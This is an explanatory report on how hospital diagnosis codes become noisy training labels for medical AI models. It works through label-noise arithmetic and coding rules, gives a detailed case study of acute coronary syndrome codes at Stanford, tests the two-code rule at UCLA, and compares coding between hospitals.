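# Diagnostic codes and clinical workflow as sources of error in medical AI training data

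## How a hospital diagnosis becomes a training label

Many medical AI systems use a patient's record to estimate whether the patient has a disease or will soon develop it. Developers usually build them by supervised learning, using data from thousands of past patients. For each patient, they give the model features, which are input data such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values, and a training label, which is the answer the model must learn to reproduce, such as "stroke" or "no stroke". Both come from the electronic health record, the hospital's digital record of a patient's notes, orders, results, treatments and codes.

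A patient's record has no field for their true condition, so developers use a proxy as the training label, commonly a diagnosis code from the bill or a positive test result. Statisticians call disagreement between the label and the true condition "label noise". A model can still work well despite a good deal of label noise if the errors occur at the same rate for all patients. But if errors are more common for some patients than for others, the model can learn to rank patients' risk incorrectly.

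### What diagnosis codes are for

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) began as a list of 179 causes of death, introduced in 1893 by the French physician Jacques Bertillon. The World Health Organization now publishes it. An ICD-10 code is an entry in the tenth revision that someone assigns to a patient's visit for billing and statistics. American hospitals use a clinical version, ICD-10-CM, which has had 74,879 codes since October 2026, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*. The purpose of the codes changed when they began to affect payment. *Measuring Diagnoses* (O'Malley, Cook and colleagues, 2005) dates this change to October 1983, when Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began to pay hospitals for each stay according to a group that depends on the patient's ICD codes.

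A professional coder usually assigns the codes for a hospital stay, reading the chart after discharge without ever meeting the patient. In the four Tasmanian emergency departments studied in *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, however, clinicians chose the codes themselves, in a specialty where coding is a much lower priority than patient care.

Developers like codes because every hospital stay already has them in computer-readable form. The alternative is chart review, in which clinicians read each record and decide what the patient had. *Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning for Identifying Incident Stroke* notes that chart review remains the accepted standard for stroke but is time-consuming. It is also hard to repeat. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and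 Preparation* that a hospital re-testing its model a year after installing it needs the same experts to label new patients by the same procedure, which is rarely feasible. Datasets built from codes can also be much larger than those in which the codes have been checked. Campbell, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, reviewed 280 studies that had checked codes against a better source, and the median study covered 799 patients. Yin, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-Learned Codes from EHR Data Predict Hard Outcomes*, used the codes from 894,154 outpatient visits by US veterans.

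### From the bedside to the dataset

An imaginary patient, a woman of 70, has weakness in her right arm for ten minutes one morning. She may have had a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain. By the time she reaches hospital, the weakness has gone. She mentions the arm and a headache, but not the patch of blurred vision that she hardly noticed. The first error can enter here, before anyone records anything, because the patient leaves something out or the doctor fails to ask.

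The doctor then decides which tests to order. That choice depends on the doctor's knowledge, what the hospital has available and, as Albu and colleagues point out, the hospital's procedures. If nobody orders a scan, there is no finding from it to record. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found that physicians over-test some patients for heart attack and under-test others.

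Clinicians have to interpret test results, and for some conditions the tests provide little evidence. When O'Malley and colleagues wrote, no blood test or scan could confirm a TIA, so the diagnosis depended on the clinician's skill. They cite overall agreement between assessors of only 57 percent. Abnormal results can also be left out of the codes. Suppose our patient's blood test shows raised creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, and nobody comments on it. Under US rules, coders don't code an abnormal inpatient result unless the clinician has marked it as significant. A developer who builds a model of kidney disease from codes will therefore count her as healthy, even though the abnormal value is in the same database.

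The clinician then writes a note. Clinicians use many names for one condition, and the name they choose can change the code. Under the older ICD-9, one doctor could write "intracerebral haemorrhage" and another "cerebrovascular accident" for the same patient. Both could be correct, yet lead the coder to different codes. Clinicians also forget to write things down. O'Malley and colleagues report that omissions accounted for more than 40 percent of physicians' errors in a 1985 study of 1,829 Veterans Administration records.

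Our patient's discharge summary reads "probable TIA". How the coder records this depends on whether she was an inpatient or an outpatient. CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026) require coders to treat an inpatient diagnosis that is still "probable", "suspected" or even "still to be ruled out" at discharge as if it were established. For outpatients, the coder must leave out the uncertain diagnosis and code the symptom instead. So if the hospital admitted the woman, she has a TIA code. If the emergency department examined her and sent her home with the same "probable TIA" in the notes, she has a code for weakness.

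Under CMS and NCHS rules, coders also need only the clinician's statement that the patient has a condition to assign its code, and they don't consider the medical criteria behind that judgement. They should ask the clinician when the documents conflict, but they aren't expected to check the diagnosis against the scan, so a coder can follow every rule and still produce a wrong label. Coders also disagree with each other. In the 1985 study, 11 experienced coders reviewed 471 records, knowing their work would be checked, and disagreed on at least one data field in more than half of them.

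Software then uses the codes to sort the stay into a payment group, and the codes go on to the billing department. Some errors at this stage increase the hospital's payment. O'Malley and colleagues give the example of coding a urinary tract infection as septicaemia, a dangerous infection of the blood, which at the time added more than $2,000. A physician attests to the final list, often in a hurry.

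Finally, an engineer copies the codes into a research database and a developer turns them into labels. The developer must decide which codes count as the disease, because there are usually several. Most codes don't show when the doctor made the diagnosis, so they are poorly suited to questions about events during a stay. The developer usually labels every patient without a qualifying code 0. That 0 can mean that doctors ruled out the disease, that they found it but nobody coded it, or that nobody looked for it.

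### Counting the errors

Researchers measure how good a label is by comparing it with a reference standard, a better source such as chart review or a laboratory value. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 patients, 100 of whom truly have the disease.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code present | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Code absent | 40 | 882 | 922 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

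Sensitivity is the share of true cases that receive the label, here 60 of 100, or 60 percent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that do not receive it, here 882 of 900, or 98 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of labelled cases that are true, here 60 of 78, or 77 percent. Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 6 correct labels and 20 false ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to 23 percent. A developer therefore cannot safely apply a positive predictive value measured in a specialist clinic to a general ward.

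In practice, diagnostic codes vary more in the share of true cases they miss than in the share of non-cases they wrongly include. Across the studies that Campbell and colleagues reviewed, the middle half of results ranged from 44.0 to 91.4 percent for sensitivity and from 90.0 to 99.6 percent for specificity. These figures are only as reliable as the reference standard used to calculate them. Comparing the code with the doctor's written diagnosis shows how accurately the coder recorded that diagnosis, but not whether the doctor was right, a question that O'Malley and colleagues thought researchers had neglected.

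The usual measure of a prediction model is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model scores a random positive patient above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the labels are diagnostic codes, a positive patient is one who has the code. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every patient's predicted risk would not change it.

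### When the errors are the same for everyone

Let *p* be a patient's true risk of having the disease, given the features. Suppose that a fraction *a* of true cases goes uncoded and that a fraction *b* of non-cases receives the code anyway. In the table *a* is 0.40 and *b* is 0.02. There are two routes to a code: the patient has the disease and the coder catches it, or the patient does not have it and receives the code by mistake. Adding the two gives

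probability of a code = (1 − *a*) × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*) = (1 − *a* − *b*) × *p* + *b*.

A model trained on codes learns the left-hand side, the probability of a code. With the table's error rates, a patient whose true risk is 0.30 has a 0.194 probability of a code, and a patient whose true risk is 0.10 has a 0.078 probability. Both numbers are too low as estimates of disease, but the patient at higher risk still ranks first. For any two patients, the difference between their code probabilities is (1 − *a* − *b*) times the difference between their true risks, so the order stays the same as long as *a* and *b* sum to less than 1. If they sum to exactly 1, every patient has the same probability of a code and the labels carry no information. If they sum to more than 1, the order reverses.

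The cut-off does change. A doctor who wants to treat everyone with a true risk above 20 percent would have to set the alarm at a code probability of 13.6 percent. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) describes it as well known that, with constant error rates, the best classifier for noisy labels differs from the best one for clean labels only in its threshold. A team that does not know *a* and *b* will not know where to set that threshold.

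Errors in the codes also lower the measured AUROC, which is how often the model scores a patient with a code above a patient without one. In the table, 23 percent of the patients with a code are healthy and about 4 percent of those without one are ill, so a model whose true AUROC is 0.85 would score about 0.75 against these codes.

A model might do better than the labels it learned from if human errors are spread evenly, because it averages over them as it learns from hundreds of thousands of visits. Yin and colleagues trained a model to estimate how likely each visit was to receive each of 200 blocks of ICD codes. Its estimates predicted death or rehospitalisation within 90 days better than the codes people had assigned. The comparison slightly favours the model, though, since 200 probabilities hold more information than one assigned block, whatever the quality of the coding.

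Even under constant error rates, this tolerance of label errors is limited, because it describes what a flexible model learns from unlimited data. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, cite an earlier result that simple linear classifiers, trained in a standard way, can drop to near-random guessing when labels flip at random.

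### When coding depends on the patient

There is no evidence in the path from bedside to dataset that *a* and *b* are the same for every patient. The admission rule alone gives two patients with the same illness different chances of receiving a code. Menon and colleagues prove that the equation still holds when *a* and *b* vary from patient to patient, but the ranking is no longer guaranteed to hold.

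Suppose there are no false codes, so *b* is 0 and the probability of a code is the true risk times the coding sensitivity. Patients in group A have a true risk of 0.20, but coders catch only 0.3 of their cases, perhaps because they go to a busy clinic where clinicians write short notes. Patients in group B have a true risk of 0.15 and a coding sensitivity of 0.8.

| | True risk | Coding sensitivity | Apparent risk | Per 1,000 patients |
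|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 200 ill, 60 coded |
| Group B | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 150 ill, 120 coded |

The model will estimate group B's risk as twice group A's, even though group A is sicker. The error rates in each group sum to less than 1, so meeting that condition does not prevent this error. The order reverses whenever the ratio between the groups' shares of cases coded is larger than the ratio between their risks. Here coders catch group B's cases at 2.7 times the rate they catch group A's, while group A is only 1.3 times as likely to be ill.

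This happens only if the difference in coding is correlated with an input the model receives. If charts were randomly assigned to careful and careless coders, the difference would average out and *a* would in effect be constant. But if the careless coders all worked at one hospital, and the model received the hospital's name or anything correlated with it, such as the patients' postcodes, it would learn their coding errors as a feature of the disease.

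Some patient-dependent noise is harmless. Menon and colleagues show that a model still ranks patients correctly by risk if errors are concentrated among those whose true risk is near 50 percent and the balance between the two kinds of error meets a further condition. They also show that if missed codes and false codes are equally likely for any given patient, the model still sorts patients correctly into those above and below a 50 percent risk. Neither result is much help with hospital data. Coding errors are surely more common in hard cases, but they are also more common with short notes and outpatient visits, which have no fixed relation to risk. Missed codes are far more common than false ones, at least for most diseases, and doctors often act on risks well below 50 percent.

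There is direct evidence that coders' errors follow patterns. For *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Noise*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2021), most of them at the medical-coding company CodaMetrix, had expert coders recheck 29,826 radiology notes. The experts agreed with the original set of codes on 65 percent of the notes. The original coders had repeatedly entered a symptom, such as low back pain, where the note supported a specific diagnosis, such as a narrowed spinal canal. The team then trained a simple classifier to predict codes from the text of 174,532 notes, using the original codes as labels. Its mean average precision, which measures how highly it ranks the correct notes, was 88.5 percent when scored against original codes and 48.1 percent against the experts' codes. The experts kept the code for low back pain on three of the ten notes the classifier ranked highest for it.

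If the errors had been purely random, the classifier should have scored better on the clean codes than on the original ones, as in the AUROC example above. Instead, it had learned the coders' habit, which raised its score on the original codes. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) makes the general point that scores against noisy labels can substantially overstate accuracy on clean ones. The size of the drop in the radiology notes should be read with some caution, because average precision also falls when the correct answers become rarer, and the experts were checking codes against notes, not against patients.

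More data does not correct this error, because a larger dataset reduces random variation around 0.06 and 0.12 without moving either number towards 0.20 or 0.15. With 100 patients in each group, chance would occasionally put group A first, but with 10,000 in each it almost never would, and the model would rank the groups in the wrong order with high confidence. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospital does not reveal the error either, because the same coders assign their labels.

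A better algorithm cannot recover the true risk from the codes alone. An apparent risk of 0.06 is equally consistent with a true risk of 0.20 and a coding sensitivity of 0.3, or a true risk of 0.075 and a sensitivity of 0.8. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as a reference standard for some of the patients or an assumption about how the errors arise. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) concluded in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that both the outcomes and the inputs in health data contain measurement error, and that algorithms trained on them can reproduce existing mistakes and even magnify them.

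### Wrong labels, missing tests and revealing features

Errors come from the inputs as well as the labels. The cases in this report involve three different failures, and each needs a different remedy.

A label can be wrong even when evidence for the right one exists. The woman's "probable TIA" was coded as a TIA, but a later scan may have shown that a migraine or seizure was more likely. A reviewer who reads her chart can correct the label.

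A label can also be missing because nobody did the test. If a second patient has the same ten minutes of weakness, but his doctor suspects a trapped nerve and sends him home, his row will contain a 0. In the equation he looks like any other uncoded case, but a chart reviewer will find nothing to correct because the test that could have provided evidence was never done. Economists call such outcomes selective labels because they exist only for patients whom someone decided to test or treat.

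Finally, features can reveal the answer even when the label is right. Suppose the model's inputs show that a doctor ordered an urgent brain scan and started the woman on aspirin. The model can predict the TIA code very well from those two entries without learning anything about blood vessels. Workflow bias is the general name for patterns that come from how care is organised and ordered, not from the patient's body. It becomes label leakage when a feature reveals the outcome and, at the moment clinicians need the prediction, either would not be available or would add nothing to what they already know. Albu and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts death at the point when staff disconnect the ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care. Such a model would have an excellent AUROC, and work on the labels would not improve it because they are already correct.

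## Acute coronary syndrome codes that record ruled-out cases

Acute coronary syndrome (ACS) is a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. It includes heart attacks and unstable angina, in which blood tests show no muscle damage. The most urgent form is the ST-elevation heart attack (STEMI), which doctors recognise from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Guidelines call for an ECG within ten minutes of arrival for anyone who might have ACS, and by then the patient has often met only a registration clerk.

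Emergency physicians at Stanford University have built a model to help choose who gets an early ECG. *Maximizing Equity in Acute Coronary Syndrome Screening across Sociodemographic Characteristics of Patients* (2023) describes a version that estimates a patient's chance of acute coronary syndrome (ACS) from age, sex, chest pain and other typical symptoms. Its training label was a billing code for ACS. When the researchers applied it to 279,132 past visits, it identified 82 percent of the patients with an ACS code, compared with 73 percent for existing practice, using the same number of ECGs. In *In Vitro to In Vivo Translation of AI for Clinical Use* (2024), Bunney, Miller and colleagues built the model into the hospital's live record system and ran it silently, with no effect on care. They tested whether the software reproduced the model's decisions, which it did 96 percent of the time,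 but not whether the ACS codes were right.

### Checking the codes against the charts

Amponsah, Bunney and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Acute Coronary Syndrome ICD Codes as Training Labels for Clinical AI*, studied that question using ten years of records covering 619,599 adult emergency visits. An earlier analysis from the project, *Validation of Acute Coronary Syndrome International Classification of Diseases Codes* (2026), identifies the setting as Stanford's emergency department from January 2015 to December 2024. It describes the code list only as "previously validated". A typical list, from the Swedish chest pain study *Performance of computerized self-reported medical history taking and HEAR score*, has I20.0 for unstable angina, I21.0 to I21.9 for heart attack and I24.0 to I24.9 for other acute shortages of blood to the heart. Stanford's list must also have included ICD-9 codes,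 because American hospitals did not switch to ICD-10 until October 2015.

The choice of code list can change how many visits count as ACS. The 2023 screening study and the 2026 study covered the same hospital in overlapping years, but 0.50 percent of visits had ACS in the first and about 0.96 percent had an ACS code in the second. The studies must have differed in their definitions or in the patients they included, so the error rates below may not hold exactly for the 2023 model's labels.

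The reviewers could not read all 600,000 charts. According to the earlier analysis, they read the chart of every visit with an ACS code. They also read the charts of visits without one if the patient had both a code for coronary artery disease and a raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. All other visits counted as free of ACS. The reference standard was the final diagnosis that the treating team had documented, and the reviewers did not diagnose the patients afresh.

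Amponsah and colleagues found 1,647 false positives and 257 false negatives. The remaining counts follow from their percentages, to within about ten patients.

| | ACS in the chart | No ACS in the chart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS code | 4,320 | 1,647 | 5,967 |
| No ACS code | 257 | 613,375 | 613,632 |
| Total | 4,577 | 615,022 | 619,599 |

Sensitivity was 94.4 percent, specificity 99.7 percent and positive predictive value 72.4 percent. Code and chart disagreed in 1,904 visits, or 0.31 percent of all visits, but more than a quarter of the patients with an ACS code did not have ACS. The disagreement rate is low because in 99 percent of all visits the patient had neither the code nor the disease. The earlier analysis is wrong to give 3 in 1,000 as the share of ACS-coded visits that were not ACS, because that is a share of all visits. The correct share, calculated from its own figures,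 is 287 in 1,000.

High overall agreement is weak evidence of accurate coding when a disease is rare. If Stanford's coders had never used an ACS code, their records would still have agreed with the charts in 99.26 percent of visits. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81 in the earlier analysis, which is good but less striking than 99.7 percent.

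The rarity of ACS also explains the low positive predictive value. So many patients did not have ACS that a false positive rate of just 0.27 percent produced the 1,647 wrong codes. If ACS were ten times as common and the error rates stayed the same, the positive predictive value would be 97 percent. It can be close to zero when the condition is rarer and the test is less accurate. In *Performance of Emergency Department Screening Criteria for an Early ECG*, Yiadom, Baugh and colleagues (2017) studied seven American emergency departments where 0.09 percent of the patients screened had a STEMI. Of the patients with a STEMI, 87 percent received an early ECG, and specificity was 89 percent, but only 0.69 percent of the early ECGs were for a patient with a STEMI.

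### How a ruled-out heart attack gets a code

In 80.3 percent of the false positives, about 1,320 visits, clinicians had suspected ACS and later ruled it out. These patients make up 22 percent of everyone with an ACS code.

The admission rule under which the woman with the weak arm received a TIA code may be part of the explanation, since it also requires an inpatient's "possible ACS" to be coded as ACS. CMS and NCHS justify the rule by saying that the tests, observation and first treatment for a suspected disease correspond most closely to those for the established disease. A patient who comes in with crushing chest pain needs repeated troponin tests and a heart monitor whether or not the cause turns out to be a heart attack, so the code is a reasonable record of what the hospital did.

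But the rule applies only to diagnoses that are still uncertain at discharge. If the discharge summary states that the team ruled out ACS, the coder should code the chest pain instead. Some of the 1,320 codes probably come from summaries that nobody updated after the last negative test. Others may come from the ordering screen. Kang, Tseng and Wei (2026), in *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, found codes entered this way in charts at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where the record system requires a diagnosis with every order. ICD has no code for checking whether a patient has an aortic aneurysm, so doctors who ordered the test often entered the code for an aneurysm.

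German emergency departments record how certain a diagnosis is alongside its code, for example as "suspected" or "confirmed". Developers can use this field to separate suspected cases from confirmed ones, and the difference is large. *Establishing Syndromic Surveillance of Acute Coronary Syndrome, Myocardial Infarction, and Stroke* followed 21,786 German emergency visits that met a broad definition of ACS through to hospital discharge. Only 17.6 percent ended with a heart attack code, while 19.7 percent ended with a code for throat or chest pain.

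### What a model learns from ruled-out cases

The earlier equation for the probability of a code had a constant, *b*, for the share of non-cases that receive the code anyway. Here *b* depends on which patients doctors suspect of having ACS, because they rule it out only in those patients.

A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. In the seven departments that Yiadom and colleagues studied in 2017, 19 percent of visits included both an ECG and a troponin test. If Stanford's share was similar, its doctors investigated and cleared about 113,000 patients over the ten years, and roughly 1.2 percent of those patients kept an ACS code. Leaving aside the other false positives,

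probability of a code = 0.944 × *p* + 0.012 × *w*,

where *p* is the patient's true risk of ACS and *w* is the probability that doctors investigate the patient for ACS and find none.

In a hypothetical example, a 78-year-old woman with breathlessness and nausea has a true risk of 2.0 percent, but doctors suspect a heart problem in few such cases, so her *w* is 0.20. A 45-year-old man with chest pain has a true risk of 1.8 percent, but doctors investigate nearly everyone like him, so his *w* is 0.95. The probability of receiving a code is 2.1 percent for her and 2.8 percent for him. A model trained on the codes would rank him above her, even though her true risk is higher, because it has partly learned which patients doctors tend to investigate.

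The average risk in this population is 0.74 percent, so an error of about one percentage point matters, though it would not in a patient with a 30 percent risk. The threshold for an early ECG is also low. One fault that Bunney and colleagues had to correct in their silent trial was a missing fourth decimal place in the model's threshold.

A model trained on these codes would still rank most pairs of patients correctly, since doctors' suspicion generally rises with true risk. Its errors should be concentrated among patients whose symptoms don't suggest a heart attack, who most need a better screen. *Fallacy of Median Door-to-ECG Time* (Yiadom, Gong and colleagues, 2022) examined 676 patients with a STEMI at ten American emergency departments. Of those who had their ECG within ten minutes, 87.4 percent had reported chest pain, compared with 63.3 percent of those who waited longer. The late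 group also included more women and more Black patients. If ruled-out cases lead a model to put extra weight on chest pain, it would do worse for patients like those in the late group.

### Are the codes good enough for screening?

Amponsah and colleagues conclude that the codes are suitable labels for screening models, where missing ACS matters more than over-identifying it. The codes miss few documented cases, and most of their errors are false positives.

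This argument does not hold when the number of ECGs is fixed, because false positives in the labels then do more than make the model more cautious. The 2023 study set its model's cut-off so that 22 percent of patients would get an early ECG, the same share as in existing practice. Under that limit, a patient whom the model flags for resembling past ruled-out cases takes a place that could have gone to someone at higher risk. This problem would be smaller at a hospital willing to do more ECGs. The study also tested letting either the clerk or the model call for an ECG, which raised the share of patients needing one to 33 percent.

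Ruled-out cases can also make a screening model look better than it is. Suppose a model flags 82 percent of patients with an ACS code, and 27.6 percent of those codes are wrong. The ruled-out patients mostly came in with obvious symptoms, so the model might flag 95 percent of them. It would then catch only 77 percent of the patients who really have ACS. The model could instead look worse than it is if it flagged few of the ruled-out patients, but that seems unlikely for a model that relies on chest pain.

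The paper also presents it as reassuring that the errors are "systematic and interpretable rather than random". Random errors would do less harm in training, but systematic errors are easier to repair. Because ACS is rare, a hospital can clean the positive labels by reviewing fewer than 1 percent of its visits. Removing the ruled-out cases alone would raise the positive predictive value from 72 to about 93 percent. Stanford's team has already reviewed these charts, so it could train the model once on the codes and once on the corrected labels, then compare which patients each version flags. That would test the conclusion much more directly than sensitivity and specificity do.

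The false negatives are less worrying. In 86.0 percent of them (221 visits), the team had documented ACS but the coder left it out. Even if coders caught 98 percent of cases in one group of patients and 90 percent in another, a model would rank the two groups' risks in the wrong order only if their true risks differed by less than about 9 percent.

### Cases the reviewers could not find

The sensitivity of 94.4 percent is an upper limit because of how the reviewers chose their charts. Unstable angina does not raise troponin, so the reviewers would normally not have seen the chart of a patient with unstable angina and no ACS code. The same is true of a patient with an uncoded heart attack and no code for coronary artery disease. If one in every 1,000 visits without an ACS code was a missed case of this kind, the true sensitivity would be 83 percent, while the specificity would hardly change.

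Heart attacks that nobody diagnosed are harder to detect. The reference standard is the treating team's own diagnosis, so these patients count as correct negatives, and reading more charts would not help find them. A later section covers attempts to estimate how many such cases there are.

Heart attack codes look far worse when laboratory results are the reference standard. Whitlock, Leroy and colleagues (2024), in *ICD Codes are Insufficient to Create Datasets for Machine Learning*, searched All of Us, a large American research database, for heart attack patients. They found 14,875 by ICD-10 code and 23,598 by laboratory result, with only 6,531 in both groups. Laboratory results confirmed 44 percent of the coded patients, and 28 percent of the patients with a positive laboratory result had the code. Laboratory results are also an imperfect standard, because kidney failure and severe infections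 can raise the blood markers of heart damage, and a research database may lack results from the hospital that treated the heart attack.

### How ACS compares with other conditions

Stanford's ACS codes do well compared with other diagnostic codes. Their sensitivity and specificity are both in the top quarter of results from the 280 studies that Campbell and colleagues reviewed. Their positive predictive value is in the middle half, between 59.4 and 91.1 percent. Campbell and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which the sensitivity of heart attack codes ranged from 36 to 94 percent, depending on whether researchers counted secondary diagnoses as well as the main one and whether they accepted "possible" heart attacks.

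These comparisons are rough, partly because the reference standards are uneven. Campbell and colleagues judged 44.6 percent of the studies to be at high risk of bias in their reference standard. About 89 percent of the studies measured positive predictive value but only 70 percent measured sensitivity, presumably because sensitivity requires looking for cases among patients without the code. Only six of the 280 studies used emergency department records as their main source.

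That last gap matters because developers often use accuracy figures from another setting. *Retrospective validation of a machine learning clinical decision support tool* used ten ICD-10 codes as its "gold standard" for heart attack and counted every visit without one as negative. To support this choice, it cites studies showing that the codes are accurate in databases of hospitalised patients. Heart attacks are more common among admitted patients than among emergency department patients overall, so a positive predictive value from such a database will tend to be too high for the emergency department.

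A narrower code can avoid much of the rule-out problem. For a 2022 study, Yiadom and colleagues reviewed 2,045 records with codes for STEMI alone and found that 8 percent of the patients had a different diagnosis. Doctors can usually recognise a STEMI from the ECG, so there is less time for a suspicion to be recorded and left in place. Another 7 percent of the patients did have a STEMI, but it happened after admission, and the ECG in the emergency department had not shown one. Their diagnosis is correct, but it is the wrong label for training a model to detect STEMIs on arrival.

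### Requiring two codes instead of one

A common way to remove false positives is to count a patient as ill only if the code appears at least twice, on the reasoning that a suspicion may produce one code but a real chronic disease will be coded repeatedly. Kang and colleagues tested this for 23 chronic conditions, using records of 780,873 adults treated at UCLA between 2013 and 2019. For each condition they reviewed 20 charts of patients with at least one code and 20 of patients with at least two.

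On average, requiring the second code raised the positive predictive value from 90 to 94 percent and excluded 38 percent of the patients, but the results differed widely between conditions.

| Condition | Positive predictive value, one code or more | Positive predictive value, two codes or more | Patients lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance use disorders | 75% | 100% | 52% |
| Hyperthyroidism | 63% | 75% | 30% |
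| Osteoporosis | 75% | 75% | 28% |
| Blood cancers | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Colon polyp | 100% | 100% | 65% |

The two-code rule helped most with substance use disorders. Some patients had the code only because a drug screen had detected amphetamines that a doctor had prescribed for attention deficit disorder. Even for these disorders, if the percentages hold for all 36,328 patients with the code, the rule removes more correct labels (about 9,900) than wrong ones (about 9,100). For colon polyps, it removes about 25,500 patients, and the one-code sample provides no evidence that any of them were wrongly labelled.

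Requiring a second code removes one-off mistakes, but the rule seems to achieve nothing for osteoporosis, where the miscoding is a habit that recurs at every test. Doctors often entered the code when they ordered a bone scan, or when the scan showed bones that were thin but not thin enough for the diagnosis. These patients may well have another scan a few years later and receive a second code in the same way.

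These percentages are all rough because they are based on only 20 charts per rule. A result of 15 correct charts out of 20 is compatible with a true value from about 51 to 91 percent. For aortic aneurysm, the positive predictive value fell from 79 to 68 percent. That is a difference of about two charts, which could easily be chance.

The UCLA reviewers were also limited to what doctors had written down. They reported sensitivity above 80 percent for every condition, including premenstrual syndrome. Only 0.68 percent of the women had a code for that syndrome, compared with a prevalence of around 50 percent in surveys. Many women presumably never mentioned it to a doctor, so the reviewers could not find it in their charts.

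Requiring two codes for a training label also tends to exclude people who rarely see a doctor, because they have fewer chances to collect a second code. Blood cancer patients at UCLA had their diagnosis code recorded about 31 times each on average, compared with about twice for patients with colon polyps. A model trained on two-code labels would therefore partly learn how often people seek care. The rule suits ACS particularly badly, because ACS is a sudden event and the label belongs to a single visit. The rule would exclude a patient who dies of a heart attack in the emergency department, because there is no later visit at which to record a second code.

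## How diagnosis coding varies between hospitals and with payment

A code that is accurate at one hospital may be much less accurate at another, even for a condition that a blood test can define. Researchers from The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids) and Stanford Medicine in California compared codes with laboratory results for seven such conditions: acute kidney injury, anaemia, high potassium, low sodium, low blood sugar, and low counts of platelets and of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. They used admissions from June 2018 to August 2022, with 59,298 at SickKids, 24,639 of children at Stanford and 159,985 of adults at Stanford.

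For each condition, the researchers gave every admission four labels based on its laboratory results. One label marked any result outside the hospital's own normal range. The other three used fixed thresholds for mild, moderate and severe abnormality, so a child with severely low sodium also counted as a mild and a moderate case. A separate label marked whether the admission had at least one diagnosis code for the condition.

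With the laboratory labels as the reference standard, the codes had a mean sensitivity of 0.203 and a mean specificity of 0.984, so on average about four in five admissions with an abnormal result had no code for it. Most of the studies that Campbell and colleagues reviewed found much higher sensitivity. The figure here is lower partly because the laboratory labels include mild abnormalities, which US coders leave out unless a clinician has marked them as significant.

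The children at the two hospitals were similar in age, sex, length of stay and death rate, and their laboratory labels differed far less than their codes. The odds of having a code were higher at Stanford than at SickKids for all seven conditions, ranging from 2.2 times as high for low neutrophils to 18.4 times as high for high potassium. Children at SickKids had lower odds of a code for low neutrophils even though their neutrophil counts tended to be lower.

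Coding also varied between wards. At Stanford, the children's wards with more abnormal results generally had more codes. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when the rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.51 for low sodium to 0.87 for low neutrophils. At SickKids, it ranged from 0.01 for low blood sugar to 0.36 for anaemia. A model trained on SickKids' codes with the ward as a feature could easily learn which wards record diagnoses rather than which wards have the sickest children.

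The laboratory standard also has weaknesses. SickKids did fewer of every test per day in hospital, so it had fewer chances to find an abnormal result. The hospitals' normal ranges also differed, most clearly for potassium and platelets, so the same platelet count could be normal in Toronto and abnormal in California. Using fixed thresholds removes the difference in ranges but not the difference in testing. Some of the gap in codes may also come from differences in how engineers at the two hospitals extracted and stored them. But differences in testing can hardly explain an 18-fold gap in codes, because the gap in laboratory labels was much smaller.

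### Moving a model to another hospital

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals have high potassium. Coders at hospital A record 40 of the 100 cases, coders at hospital B record 5, and neither group assigns false codes. A model trained at A predicts an average risk of 4 percent, and it still predicts about 4 percent when B installs it. This underestimates the true risk, which is 10 percent. But only 0.5 percent of B's patients receive the code, so B's engineers, judging by the codes, would conclude that the model overestimates risk eightfold.

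The usual fix is recalibration, which rescales a model's predictions to match local outcomes. Here it would make the model worse by lowering the average prediction to a twentieth of the true risk, and an alarm set at 3 percent would almost never sound. B's engineers would not see the problem in the AUROC, which would barely change if each hospital missed cases at the same rate for all its patients.

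A model trained on both hospitals' data could still learn each hospital's coding habits. SickKids tests its patients less often than Stanford does, so a model that receives the number of tests could use it to distinguish the two hospitals.

Codes cause a related problem when developers use them as features. In the example, about 6 percent of patients without the code at hospital A have high potassium, compared with nearly 10 percent at B. A model trained at A would underestimate the risk of high potassium in patients without the code at B.

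### Codes that fail to predict death, or predict it backwards

If the record omits enough diagnoses, a real link between illness and death can disappear from the data. *Risk scores built on diagnosis codes alone stopped predicting death* (Talby, 2026) describes a study by Daskivich and colleagues (2018), who followed 1,596 American veterans with prostate cancer for ten years. They calculated each man's Charlson score, which adds up points for serious illnesses, once from the clinicians' notes and once from the problem list, the running list of diagnoses in his electronic record. The problem list contained 46 percent of the diabetes cases and only 8 percent of the heart attacks found in the notes.

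Ten-year mortality from causes other than prostate cancer rose steadily with the score from the notes: 41, 57, 64 and 83 percent for scores of 0, 1, 2, and 3 or more. For the same scores taken from the problem list, it was 55, 64, 62 and 58 percent. Many sick men scored 0 on the problem list because nobody had listed their illnesses, which raised the death rate in what should have been the healthiest group. These figures may not carry over to billing codes, which are recorded separately from problem lists. Talby also has a commercial interest, since his team at John Snow Labs builds software that calculates such scores from the full record.

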